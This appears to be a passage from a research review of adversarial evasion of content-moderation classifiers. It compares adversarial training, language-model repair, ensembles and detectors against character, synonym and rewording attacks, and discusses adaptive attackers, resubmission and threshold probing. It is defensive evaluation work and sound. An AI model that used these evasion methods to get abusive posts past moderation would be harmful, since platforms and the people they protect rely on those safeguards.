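where AUROC is another abbreviation for AUC. With TV = 0.2, the best possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The first step gives a more useful figure for a platform, which is that a detector that flags 1% of human posts can find at most 21% of machine posts.

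The theorem doesn't give the value of TV, but Sadasivan and colleagues present some evidence that it shrinks as models improve. The formula also gives the minimum TV needed for a detector to reach a given AUC, which shows that TV was not small for the generators tested so far. For example, Binoculars' AUC of 0.84 on GPT-4o is possible only if TV is at least 0.43.

The main reply to the original theorem is that a detector may have more than one text to judge. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that enough samples make detection possible unless the two sources are identical. Suppose a stylistic feature appears in 60% of machine posts and 40% of human ones, and is the only difference between them, so TV is 0.2. For 100 independent posts from one account, the count of posts with the feature has a TV of about 0.96, and the best possible AUC exceeds 0.99. *Towards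 Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that the original theorem leaves out both the number of texts and their length.

Pooling texts helps moderators with an account that posts often, provided that one source writes all its posts, but not with a single message from a new account. If an operator spreads posts over hundreds of accounts, moderators need other evidence, such as timing, to link the accounts before they can pool the texts.

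### Non-native writers and familiar texts

Detectors may wrongly flag some groups of people more often than others. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Weixin Liang and colleagues that commercial detectors wrongly marked 48–76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. This is probably because people writing in a second language use more common words and simpler sentences, which are easy for a language model to predict.

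Binoculars did far better in Hans and colleagues' own test. It correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website where learners of English ask for help, and did equally well on versions with corrected grammar. This result shows that bias against learners of English isn't inherent in every detector. However, Hans and colleagues did not retest the commercial products on these essays, so those products may still be biased. They also did not compare learners with native speakers or test short informal posts.

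Binoculars also tends to flag texts that language models have memorised as machine-generated. It placed three of 11 famous texts on the machine side of its threshold, with the US Constitution scoring lowest at 0.76. It could make the same error on a social network when people quote scripture or song lyrics.

People who write their own posts and ask a chatbot to polish them also risk being flagged. When Cui and colleagues had a model paraphrase 1,000 human texts, none of the detectors they compared stayed within their 1% limit for false flags. Whether these flags are errors depends on the rule being enforced, because a machine chose the words but the ideas and any abuse came from a person.

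### Machine authorship as evidence of abuse

Most machine-written text breaks no rule. Even in HateBench, where half the prompts asked for negative statements about a group, only 14% of the usable answers were hateful when the prompts contained no jailbreak. Much abuse is also written entirely by people, including most of what annotators produced to fool classifiers in the adversarial training projects.

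Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, machines wrote 20,000 of them, and 1% of each kind are abusive. A detector that finds half the machine text and flags 0.1% of human text would flag 10,080 posts, of which about 101 are abusive. Removing every flagged post would delete nearly 10,000 harmless posts and leave about 900 of the 1,000 abusive ones online. Even if machine-written posts were five times as likely to be abusive, 95% of the flagged posts would be harmless.

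A flag can therefore only add to other evidence. HateBench gives little reason to lower the classifier's threshold for posts that a machine probably wrote. Classifiers already did better on most machine text than on human text, and a lower threshold would add to the false alarms on GPT-4's answers. The flag is more useful against a campaign, where an operator can combine it with posting volume and links between accounts. The posts may break a rule against spam or fake accounts even if none of them is hateful.

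Human review is also a weaker safeguard for these flags than for others, because a moderator can read a post and judge whether it is hateful but can't easily tell whether a machine wrote it. Hartvigsen and colleagues showed annotators a sample of machine-generated statements from ToxiGen, and for 90.5% of the statements, a majority of the annotators thought a human had written them.

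## The defences compared on the same attacks

Most of the studies so far test only one kind of defence, each with its own datasets and attacks, so their figures don't show which kind works better. Chai and colleagues tested both kinds on the same altered texts. With a single BERT classifier, having a language model repair or rephrase each post worked far better than adversarial training. When every defence used five classifiers, the gap almost disappeared.

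### Datasets, attacks and measures

The rumour dataset has 6,425 tweets about news events, 37% of them rumours. The hate speech dataset has 998 online comments, 44% of them hateful. The extremism dataset has 10,319 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, 12% of them hateful. The texts average about 20 words, which makes them closer in length to ordinary posts than the long film reviews used in many earlier tests.

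One attack changes characters, another replaces words with synonyms, and a third uses a language model to reword parts of the text. The fourth, a combined attack, finds the parts of a text that most influence the classifier and changes them at several levels. Chai and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times.

They define two measures. If P(D, a) is the performance of a defended classifier D against attack a, and 𝒜 is the set of all attacks, then

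worst case: Gen(D) = min over a in 𝒜 of P(D, a)

average: Acc(D) = E over a in 𝒜 of P(D, a)

A classifier that is 90% accurate against three attacks and 10% accurate against a fourth averages 70%, but its worst case is 10%. The worst case matters most if evaders tell each other which attack works. The average is more relevant if they try different attacks, but it depends on how common each attack is. Nobody can list every attack, so the worst case over four attacks may be better than the true worst case.

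### Results with one classifier

The table gives attack success rates on the rumour dataset, and its last column is the unweighted average of the other four. The combined attack had the highest success rate against every defence shown.

| Defence | Characters | Synonyms | Rewording | Combined | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% | 50.6% |
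| Adversarial training, mixup variant | 46.0% | 53.2% | 46.5% | 73.0% | 54.7% |
| Adversarial training, shifted word vectors | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% | 57.3% |
| Detection and restoration | 31.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Language-model repair | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% | 23.7% |
| Rephrase and average | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% | 21.9% |

(The mixup variant also trains on blends of the classifier's internal representations of an original text and its altered version.)

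Adversarial training used the first three attacks but not the combined one. It cut the success of the first three by only 4–10 points and that of the combined attack by 12. The training evidently had little effect even on the attacks it used, so new attacks do not seem to be its main weakness. The combined attack is also only partly new, because it changes text at levels that the training attacks already covered.

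Most of the benefit of rephrasing seems to come from the language model, not from averaging. A method that averages over versions with randomly swapped synonyms let through 61.4% of combined attacks, and one that fills in hidden words with BERT let through 73.8%. A single repair by the same Llama model used for rephrasing came within three points of the full method, and did better against rewording. This test of repair was also fairer than Moraffah and colleagues' original experiment, because Chai and colleagues removed the correct label from the prompt.

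The single-classifier methods rank in much the same order by worst-case success rate on the other two datasets. The last two rows are for systems with five classifiers.

| Defence | Rumours | Hate speech | Extremism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| Adversarial training | 63.4% | 63.6% | 65.1% |
| Adversarial training, mixup variant | 73.0% | 44.4% | 63.0% |
| Detection and restoration | 41.2% | 39.4% | 44.3% |
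| Language-model repair | 34.5% | 40.0% | 44.8% |
| Rephrase and average | 31.9% | 34.1% | 42.0% |
| Five classifiers with adversarial training | 27.0% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Five classifiers with rephrase and average | 19.7% | 26.2% | 31.0% |

These results conflict with the paper's review of earlier work, where Chai and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Qiu and colleagues and write that methods that improve the classifier are "generally more effective" than those that detect and correct altered inputs. On all three datasets, both methods that correct the input beat every method that changed a single BERT classifier. The older view may predate repair by language models, but that would not explain why detection and restoration, which uses a trained detector and simple random changes, also beat adversarial training by more than 20 points on each dataset.

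The older view looks better if ensembles count as a way of improving the classifier. In the worst case, an ensemble of five classifiers with adversarial training beat one classifier with rephrasing by about 5 points on rumours, 1 on hate speech and 9 on extremism. This comparison may be the more useful one for an operator, because running five small classifiers probably takes much less computation than having a language model rewrite every post.

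### How much altered abuse the defences catch

Chai and colleagues altered abusive texts to evade the classifier and harmless texts to make it flag them. Each success rate above is the average of the rates for these two classes. A defence can therefore lower this average by raising fewer false alarms, even if it misses just as much abuse.

Their other figures make it possible to separate the two. Let π be the share of prohibited texts, r₁ the share of prohibited texts classified correctly after the attack, and r₀ the same share for harmless texts. Then

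accuracy = π · r₁ + (1 − π) · r₀

average recall = (r₁ + r₀) / 2

On rumours, rephrase and average had an accuracy of 67.5% and an average recall of 66.1% after the combined attack. If the test samples contained the same share of rumours as the whole dataset (π = 0.374), this gives r₁ ≈ 60% and r₀ ≈ 72%. The published precision figures fit that assumption. The table gives r₁ for three cases, counting all prohibited texts, including those that the classifier missed before any attack.

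| Defence | Rumours, combined attack | Extremism, combined attack | Extremism, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 2% | 18% |
| Adversarial training | 10% | 4% | 30% |
| Detection and restoration | 32% | 29% | 26% |
| Language-model repair | 54% | 12% | 17% |
| Rephrase and average | 60% | 21% | 15% |
| Five classifiers with adversarial training | 55% | 44% | 34% |

Repair and rephrasing clearly helped to catch altered posts in the rumour data, but they helped much less on the extremist forum. Against rewording, a classifier with rephrasing caught no more hateful sentences than one with no defence. The attack's success rate was slightly lower (42.0% instead of 45.7%) only because the classifier with rephrasing wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences. Rephrasing may have helped less on the forum because the language model softens hateful sentences. This would matter less for rumours,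 since a post can still spread a rumour in a milder tone.

Adversarial training caught twice as many reworded hateful sentences as rephrasing did, but it raised more false alarms. Adding four more classifiers improved on this result. For catching disguised hate speech, this ranking is the reverse of the one in the headline figures. But the estimates for the forum are based on few hateful sentences, so differences of a few points mean little.

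### Results when every defence has an ensemble

Chai and colleagues' full system combines rephrasing with five classifiers, a network that weights their scores, and adversarial training of both the classifiers and the network. To test whether this design was better than a combination of standard parts, they gave each competing method five classifiers too. Methods that had no way to produce several versions of a text got random synonym swaps, and those that had no way to combine scores got an existing weighting scheme. The repair methods also got adversarial training.

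The methods that learn from attack examples were trained on the character, synonym and rewording attacks. The table shows how often the combined attack then succeeded on the rumour dataset, next to the figures from the first experiment.

| Defence | First experiment | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 63.4% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial training, mixup variant | 73.0% | 15.4% |
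| Adversarial training, shifted word vectors | 72.1% | 26.4% |
| Five classifiers with adversarial training | 27.0% | 15.1% |
| Chai and colleagues' method | 31.9% | 13.2% |

(In the first experiment, their method was rephrase and average with one classifier. In the second, it was the full system.)

The full system's lead over adversarial training shrank from 32 points to 3. Chai and colleagues name the mixup variant as the best competitor, but the five-classifier method in the fourth row did slightly better, and the full system led it by about two points. After the attack, the full system was 82.9% accurate and the mixup variant 82.1%. Against the three known attacks, the full system was about two points more accurate than the best competitor, language-model repair with the additions.

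An ensemble helps so much because an alteration has to mislead several classifiers at once, and they don't all have the same weaknesses. Chai and colleagues also measured what happened when they removed or replaced parts of the full system:

| Version | Known attacks | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.6% | 13.2% |
| One classifier instead of five | 13.6–18.1% | 23.1–31.8% |
| No adversarial training | 13.6% | 16.8% |
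| Adversarial training of the classifiers only | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| Fixed weights | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Existing weighting scheme | 11.7% | 15.3% |

Using five classifiers helped most, especially against the combined attack. Adversarial training added about three points against known attacks and nearly four against the combined one, so here too it also helped against attacks not used in training. The new weighting method added one or two points.

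None of these versions removes the rephrasing. The closest test is to compare the version that uses the existing weighting scheme (15.3%) to adversarial training plus the additions (16.3%). Both use five adversarially trained classifiers and the same weighting scheme. The main difference is that the first averages over language-model rephrasings and the second over random synonym swaps. Using the language model seems to improve the result by only about one point. This estimate is rough, partly because the published table gives another competitor the same mean and standard deviation as adversarial training, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

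If that estimate is about right, an operator who already runs several adversarially trained classifiers has little reason to rephrase every post as well. Rephrasing makes more sense for an operator who has only one classifier and can't retrain it. Chai and colleagues also tested a version that leaves all five classifiers unchanged and trains only the weighting network. It did worse than the full system, but they suggest it for less severe attacks because it takes less computation.

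### How far to trust the comparison

The adversarial training in the first experiment looks unusually weak. In the Amazon tests, adversarial training cut the success of a known attack by at least 27 points. A stronger version might have closed part of the gap with rephrasing.

Zhang et al., in *Semantic Aggregated Adversarial Training Framework for Hate Speech Detection*, offer a possible explanation and a stronger method. When hateful texts are rare, developers often give them more weight in training, as Chai and colleagues did for the rumour and extremism datasets. Zhang et al. argue that this makes adversarial training overfit, which means that it learns the training texts too closely and does worse on new ones. Their limit on the gap between training and test performance grows with

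(√(Σ ωᵢ²) / N) · (B + Lε)

where ωᵢ is the weight of text i, N the number of texts, B the largest output on unaltered text, L how fast the output can change and ε the size of the allowed shift. With 12% hateful texts, weighting the two classes equally makes the first factor about 56% larger than giving every text the same weight. That is only an upper limit, so the actual gap may not grow. Overfitting of this kind also can't explain why adversarial training did so little on the hate speech dataset, where the classes were nearly balanced and Chai and colleagues did not report using such weights.

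Zhang et al. counter the problem by training the classifier to keep the features of each class close together and the two classes far apart. On data from the same extremist forum, a character-level attack succeeded 15% of the time against their classifier and 38–58% of the time against seven existing detectors. Character changes evaded Chai and colleagues' adversarially trained BERT 54% of the time on this forum. The attacks and test procedures differ, so the gap between 15% and 54% doesn't measure the improvement, but it suggests Chai and colleagues' baseline was far from the best available.

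The stronger method is not reliable either. One synonym attack on the forum data still succeeded 32% of the time against it, compared with 34% against one of the existing detectors. On another of the eight datasets, character changes succeeded against it 60% of the time, more often than against five of the seven existing detectors.

Chai and colleagues say they assume that attackers know the details of the detector, but their appendix describes making one altered copy of the test set for each attack and scoring every detector on that copy. If so, no attacker searched for texts that would get through a particular repair or rephrasing step. All the defences may then look stronger than they are, especially those that rewrite the text, since the attacks were not designed to survive rewriting.

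The test samples were also small. In the first experiment, every mean accuracy on rumours is a multiple of 0.05 points, which is what 20 runs on 100 tweets each would produce, although the test set has 643. The same reasoning gives 70 comments per run for hate speech and 200 sentences for extremism, of which only about 23 would be hateful. If the runs drew repeatedly on the same small test sets, they were not independent, and the paper's significance tests overstate the certainty of small differences, such as the 2.6-point lead of rephrasing over a single repair on rumours. The 32-point gap between rephrasing and adversarial training is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

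Finally, Chai and colleagues tested their own method against other people's methods, which they had adapted themselves. They released their code and generously gave the competing methods extra parts, but they had more reason to tune their own method than the others.

### Other direct comparisons

Few other studies test both kinds of defence on one moderation task. Kurita and colleagues did so for toxic comments with disguised words, and neither defence was clearly better. They considered adversarial training limited because the developer has to know which word changes an attacker will use, and "adversaries can easily change their lexicon".

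Contrary to Chai and colleagues' results, *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German* (2022) treats adversarial training as one of the best defences and detection as less effective, citing earlier evaluations. It still chooses detection, because generating attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation. The method trains the classifier to give altered texts an extra label, "abstain". This puts a detector inside the classifier, but the detector still has to learn from examples of known attacks.

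Pruthi and colleagues tested defences on film reviews rather than on a moderation task. Their results favour repair as clearly as Chai and colleagues' first experiment does, but only against the kinds of misspelling that the Pruthi team's word recogniser had learned to correct.

The dataset can matter as much as the kind of defence. Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared only defences that change the classifier, and even among those, the method that worked best on one toxicity dataset did not work best on the other. An operator choosing between adversarial training and repair would therefore learn more from testing both against attacks on a sample of its own posts than from any published ranking.

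## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Even a test on an operator's own posts can mislead if it uses altered texts made in advance. Suppose a defence catches 95% of those texts. A user can change a removed post and try again, and if each try had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user who made 20 tries would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real users may do better, because each removal gives them a clue about what the system catches. Jian and colleagues conclude that fixed test sets understate how often moderation models miss posts from users who respond to feedback.

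Researchers met the same problem earlier with images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten detectors of altered images and concluded that these were much harder to detect than researchers had thought. Developers then began to test their defences against adaptive attackers, but often not well enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past all thirteen defences it examined, although nearly all of the developers had run adaptive tests.

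### What a sound test requires

A defence is robust only if no attack within the stated limits works, and no list of failed attacks can prove that. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask developers to try as hard as they can to defeat their own defence. They consider tests against attackers who don't know about the defence to be "of very limited utility".

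A test starts from a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In moderation, the goal is to get prohibited posts through, so attacks that make harmless posts look abusive should not count as evasion. Capabilities include the kinds of change the attacker can make and the number of tries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle.

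The attacker then has to target the whole system, including any detector and restoration step, not just the classifier. Otherwise the test only measures how well the detector catches texts that nobody designed to avoid it. Most tests of text detectors described so far have this weakness. For example, the threat model for RTD-Guard by Zhu and colleagues lets the attacker query the classifier, but doesn't mention an attacker who knows about the detector.

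Carlini and colleagues also list checks that can expose a faulty test. For example, attacks should succeed more often when the attacker may make larger changes, because all the smaller changes are still available. If they succeed less often, the attack program is missing changes that would work.

When an evaluation uses several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend finding the best attack for each text before averaging. Suppose three attacks each get a different third of the posts past moderation. Each has a success rate of 33%, but someone who tries all three on every post always succeeds. The worst-case measure in Chai and colleagues' comparison averages over texts before picking the strongest attack, so here it would give an accuracy of 67% instead of zero.

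### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that works against every change up to a certain size can be used to build a classifier that works against every change up to half that size, though the classifier is too slow to use. This limits how much easier it can be to detect an alteration than to classify the altered text, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what the text originally meant.

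Let d(x, x̂) be the distance between an original input x and an altered version x̂. Here a "detector" is a complete system that gives each input a label or rejects it as altered. It is robust at distance ε for x if it labels x correctly and, for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, gives the correct label or rejects x̂. The new classifier, which has to label everything, works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it returns a label, output that label.
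2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something that the detector accepts, and output the label it gives.
3. If there is nothing of that kind, guess.

Suppose an attacker has changed x into x̂, with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other input x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

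d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within that distance, the detector either rejects an input or labels it correctly. It accepted x′, so its label for x′ is correct. The classifier therefore correctly labels every input for which the detector was robust.

Error-correcting codes work in the same way. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect one or two flipped digits but can correct only one.

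Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of another that it labels differently. This detector is also too slow to use and may reject some unaltered inputs.

### Checking striking claims

The slow classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and according to Tramèr, a lack of data seems to limit robust image classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector with very high robustness therefore implies a breakthrough in classification, even if the resulting classifier would be impractical.

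To check a published claim, Tramèr calculates a lower limit on the share of inputs that the detector handles correctly under attack:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − error rate on unaltered inputs

Tramèr applied this to 14 image detectors and compared each claimed result with the best known classifier at half the distance. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier better than any known. One detector's figures implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30%.

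Given the theorem, such claims must reflect either a breakthrough or a weak test. Tramèr thinks weak tests are the main reason, because most of the developers used only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later defeated many of the detectors. Where developers had mathematically proved their robustness figures, the results for classification and detection matched closely. On one set of images, a classifier had a proven accuracy of 39%, and a detector had 37% against changes twice as large.

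One of the twelve suspicious claims concerns the image detector whose plain Gaussian method Yoo and colleagues improved for text. The same check can be applied to their own results. On long film reviews, robust density caught 96.6% of one attack's altered texts with a false positive rate of 10%. If BERT misclassifies about 8% of unaltered reviews, as in Li and colleagues' tests, the formula gives a robust accuracy of about 79%. If that held for every attack of the same size, it would imply a classifier with 79% accuracy against attackers who can change half as many words. The best classifier in Li and colleagues' tests kept only 40–45% accuracy on film reviews under attack. The comparison is loose because the attacks changed different numbers of words, and Yoo and colleagues didn't claim to stop every attack. But it is a reason to treat the 96.6% as a result about one fixed attack.

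### How far the theorem applies to text

The proof works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of edits needed to turn one text into another. A detector that withstands any four word changes would therefore yield a classifier that withstands any two.

For text, the search in the second step is finite. In a post of 20 words with 50 possible substitutes for each, there are about 476,000 ways to change one or two words. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for RTD-Guard, about 70 texts a second, checking them all would take almost two hours. Allowing a third change raises the number of possible texts to about 143 million.

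The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning has changed. Replacing one word can turn a hateful sentence into a harmless one, as Vidgen and colleagues' annotators did on purpose. If two such sentences are one edit apart, no detector can be robust for both at any distance of one edit or more. It would have to accept the harmless sentence as harmless, but also reject it or label it hateful because it is an altered version of the hateful one.

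Attack programs also often change a text's meaning. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) asked people to relabel altered film reviews. For one attack, the opinion expressed had reversed in 60% of the altered reviews that a detector missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. Many of the misses were therefore not true adversarial examples, because the classifier's new label was right.

The triangle inequality can fail if we instead count only changes that preserve the meaning. "Hard" can mean the same as "firm", and "firm" the same as "company", but "hard" never means "company". Two acceptable changes in a row can therefore produce a text with a different meaning. In the proof, x̂ would mean the same as x, and x′ the same as x̂, but x′ might not mean the same as x, so the label of x′ is not guaranteed. Tramèr points out a similar gap for attacks that cover one patch of an image.

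For moderation, the theorem is therefore more useful as a warning than as a precise limit. It rules out the general argument that detection must be much easier than classification, but it still allows a good detector for a narrow class of changes, such as look-alike characters, where the original text is usually easy to recover, which makes classification easy too.

### Robust density against a knowing attacker

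Yoo and colleagues tested their density detector against an attacker who knows how it works but can't see the model's parameters. Ordinary attack programs stop as soon as the label changes, but this attacker continues until the text is closer to the middle of the wrong cluster. The table gives the AUC on long film reviews for density and for FGWS, the detector based on rare words.

| Classifier and source of substitutes | Density, ordinary attack | Density, knowing attacker | Density, after adjustment | FGWS, ordinary attack | FGWS, same stronger attack |
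|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, similar word vectors | 97.7% | 94.7% | 95.6% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| RoBERTa, similar word vectors | 98.6% | 92.9% | 94.5% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| BERT, thesaurus | 95.2% | 92.4% | 94.2% | 90.8% | 92.2% |
| RoBERTa, thesaurus | 97.2% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 93.6% | 95.3% |

The adjustment briefly retrains the classifier on 80 altered texts from the ordinary attack, so that such texts lie further from both clusters. It recovered about a quarter to two thirds of the loss and hardly changed the classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews. However, the attacker didn't adapt to the adjusted model.

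Losses in AUC as small as these can accompany a large change in performance at the threshold an operator uses. Yin and colleagues tested the same detector with a similar attack, which continues until the classifier is confident in the wrong label. They set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary texts.

| Dataset | Density AUC: ordinary, stronger attack | Caught by density: ordinary, stronger attack | Caught by ADDMU: ordinary, stronger attack |
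|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.5%, 81.5% | 62.9%, 31.9% | 67.1%, 62.0% |
| News | 97.0%, 92.5% | 96.0%, 71.9% | 99.2%, 97.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 89.6%, 82.7% | 72.0%, 31.5% | 78.7%, 72.8% |

The AUC fell by only five to seven points, but on two of the datasets the detector caught at most half as many altered texts as before. Yin and colleagues exaggerate when they call this worse than random guessing, since random flags at this threshold would catch 10%. Even with the ordinary attack, their figure for restaurant reviews was far below Yoo and colleagues' 97.9%, so the two teams' tests must have differed in some other way.

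Yin and colleagues also tried a simpler method, flagging every text on which the classifier had low confidence. Against the ordinary attack, this caught 64.0% of altered short film reviews, 95.2% of news and 73.9% of restaurant reviews, about as many as the density method did. Much of the density method's success therefore seems to depend on attack programs stopping early, while the classifier's confidence is still low, which an attacker can easily avoid.

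ADDMU, Yin and colleagues' own detector, hides random words and switches off random parts of the classifier, then measures how much the prediction changes. It held up much better, but it needs about 110 runs of the classifier for each text. The stronger attack was not designed around how ADDMU works, so it did not test ADDMU against an attacker who adapts to it.

Yoo and colleagues accept that evasion is easy if the attacker can see all the parameters and optimise the density score directly, but they argue that this makes the altered text conspicuous. They approximated such an attacker with a more extreme version of the previous attack, which produced texts with more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals. But Yin and colleagues found hardly any damage from their milder version. People rated how well the meaning survived on a scale from 1 to 5. Short film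 reviews scored 3.96 after ordinary attacks and 3.90 after stronger ones, and restaurant reviews scored 4.11 and 4.08. An attacker can evidently weaken the detector a lot before readers notice much difference.

### Adversarial training for detectors

Developers can also train the detector itself on attacks that target it. The most striking results are for images. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate detector (called RADAR, but unrelated to the detector of machine-written text). With g for the detector and f for the classifier, the objective is

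min over g of E[ max over δ of ( L(f(x + δ), y) + L(g(x + δ), "altered") ) ]

The attacker looks for a small change δ to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it and the detector miss the alteration. The defender then trains the detector on these altered images, together with unaltered ones.

Before this training, the detectors had a perfect AUC against an ordinary attack, but their AUC was usually close to zero against attackers who also targeted the detector. Afterwards, adaptive attacks succeeded 0–6% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%. Because the classifier stayed the same, its accuracy on unaltered images did not change, but any image the detector wrongly flags is still an error for the whole system.

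There are good reasons to doubt that the detectors are this robust. Attack success generally fell when Lapid and colleagues allowed larger changes, the warning sign described earlier. With smaller changes it reached 17% for some detectors, and an attacker with the larger allowance could have used those same changes. The attack programs also stopped making progress after a few steps. Lapid and colleagues interpret this as resistance, but it could also mean that the programs were searching badly. Both adaptive attacks came from the same earlier paper, and one had supplied the training examples.

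Tramèr's formula supports the same conclusion. On one of the datasets, the published rates imply a robust accuracy of 81–89% for changes of up to 16 steps in each pixel's brightness, on a scale of 255. That would imply that a classifier could be equally accurate for changes of up to 8 steps. In 2021, the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was only 79% accurate for changes of up to 4 steps.

Training a detector against an attack that searches poorly doesn't prepare it for a more effective search. *GAT* (2019) describes another, earlier example, in which a separate image detector is adversarially trained for each class. Its claims were among the twelve that Tramèr found suspiciously strong, and the detector was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues got past.

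For text, the 2025 paper *Iron Sharpens Iron* uses adversarial training on a detector, but it concerns machine-written text rather than disguised abuse. Lapid and colleagues found that training a detector adversarially takes much more computation than training a classifier. It could be harder still for text, because an attack program can't change words gradually and has to search through substitutes at every round.

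### Cost, secrecy and variation

A detector that a determined attacker can evade may still be worth having if it makes evasion difficult. In Yoo and colleagues' test, for one combination of attack and classifier, the stronger attack needed an average of 786 queries per text instead of 625. This 26% increase matters little if a program sends the queries, but it could matter if a person has to submit each one as a post that might lead to a suspension. The attack also relied on the classifier's confidence, which a platform normally doesn't show to users. However, one person can do this work and share the result with many others.

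Some image detectors seem harder to evade. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), an attacker who knew of the detector could turn only 14% of the detected images into undetected ones. But the developers ran this test themselves, and their attack closely resembled one that other researchers had designed for a different detector. Tramèr and colleagues identify reusing attacks in this way as a common reason why adaptive tests miss weaknesses.

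A detector can also create problems for the platform, because attackers can deliberately trigger false alarms. Rusert found that such attacks cut the accuracy of three text detectors by 36–61 points on average, although a simple check of the classifier's confidence restored much of the lost accuracy.

Keeping the detector secret would help against some attackers. However, Carlini and colleagues accept a secret as part of a defence only if the operator can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A detector's design fails the first condition because a new one takes time to build. A threshold is easy to replace but fails the second, because users can estimate it from which posts get through. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) warns that defences that work only when attackers can't see inside the model may depend on obscurity rather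 than robustness. Secrecy would also have done little against Yin and colleagues' attack, which used no information about the detector and continued until the classifier was confident.

Random variation meets both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions, because the system makes a new random choice each time. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, reports that randomising both the training and the use of spam and intrusion filters made them more robust. But randomness also gives a persistent user more chances. If a system catches a given post with probability p on each independent try, it catches all of N identical submissions with probability

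p^N

If a system has an independent 90% chance of catching a post each time it is submitted, the chance of catching it all ten times is 35%. A system with fixed random choices gives the same post the same result every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, confirmed that an image defence that takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies was weaker against repeated attempts than a fixed version of the same defence, even with 100 copies per vote. They also found that randomness wasn't usually the source of a defence's robustness. The exception was a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it, which was 88% accurate with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. But alternating between two fixed patterns gave 83%, and three were enough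 to match fresh noise.

The same problem could affect text repair that hides random words or generates new rephrasings each time. An operator could stop simple resubmission by storing its decision on each post and applying it to identical copies, but a user could still get a new random draw by changing a comma.

Combining detectors that look for different signs may be a better way to vary the defence. In Yoo and colleagues' test, the changes that made altered texts harder for the density detector to catch made them easier for FGWS to catch, and FGWS overtook density in one of the four cases. An attacker would have to evade both at once, probably with fewer words to choose from. But if each detector flags 10% of ordinary posts, the two together could flag up to 20%. Nobody has shown how well the pair would work against an attacker who targets both.

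## False alarms, missed abuse and the cost of keeping up

Most tests of detectors for altered text set the threshold so that about one in ten ordinary texts triggers a false alarm. Altered abuse is a small share of all posts on a platform, so a detector with that threshold mostly flags ordinary posts. Adversarial training may instead cause a classifier to miss more undisguised abuse. How much either problem matters depends on how common altered abuse is.

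### How many flags are right

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 are altered abuse. The table compares one detector at a loose threshold and at a strict one.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Altered abuse flagged | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Altered abuse missed | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Other posts flagged | 99,000 | 990 |
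| Share of flags that are right | 7.5% | 75% |

If π is the share of posts that are altered abuse, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The loose setting is realistic because FGWS, the detector based on rare words, performed this well on short film reviews altered with thesaurus synonyms, whereas the strict setting is an assumption.

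The loose threshold finds 5,000 more abusive posts than the strict one but also flags 98,010 more ordinary posts, or about 20 false alarms for each extra abusive post. If a moderator needs half a minute per post, reading all the flagged posts takes about 890 hours with the loose threshold and 33 hours with the strict one. That is about ten minutes of extra reading for each extra abusive post found, which may be worthwhile for threats of violence but probably not for mild insults. If the operator removes flagged posts without review, it wrongly removes about 20 more ordinary posts for each extra abusive post it catches.

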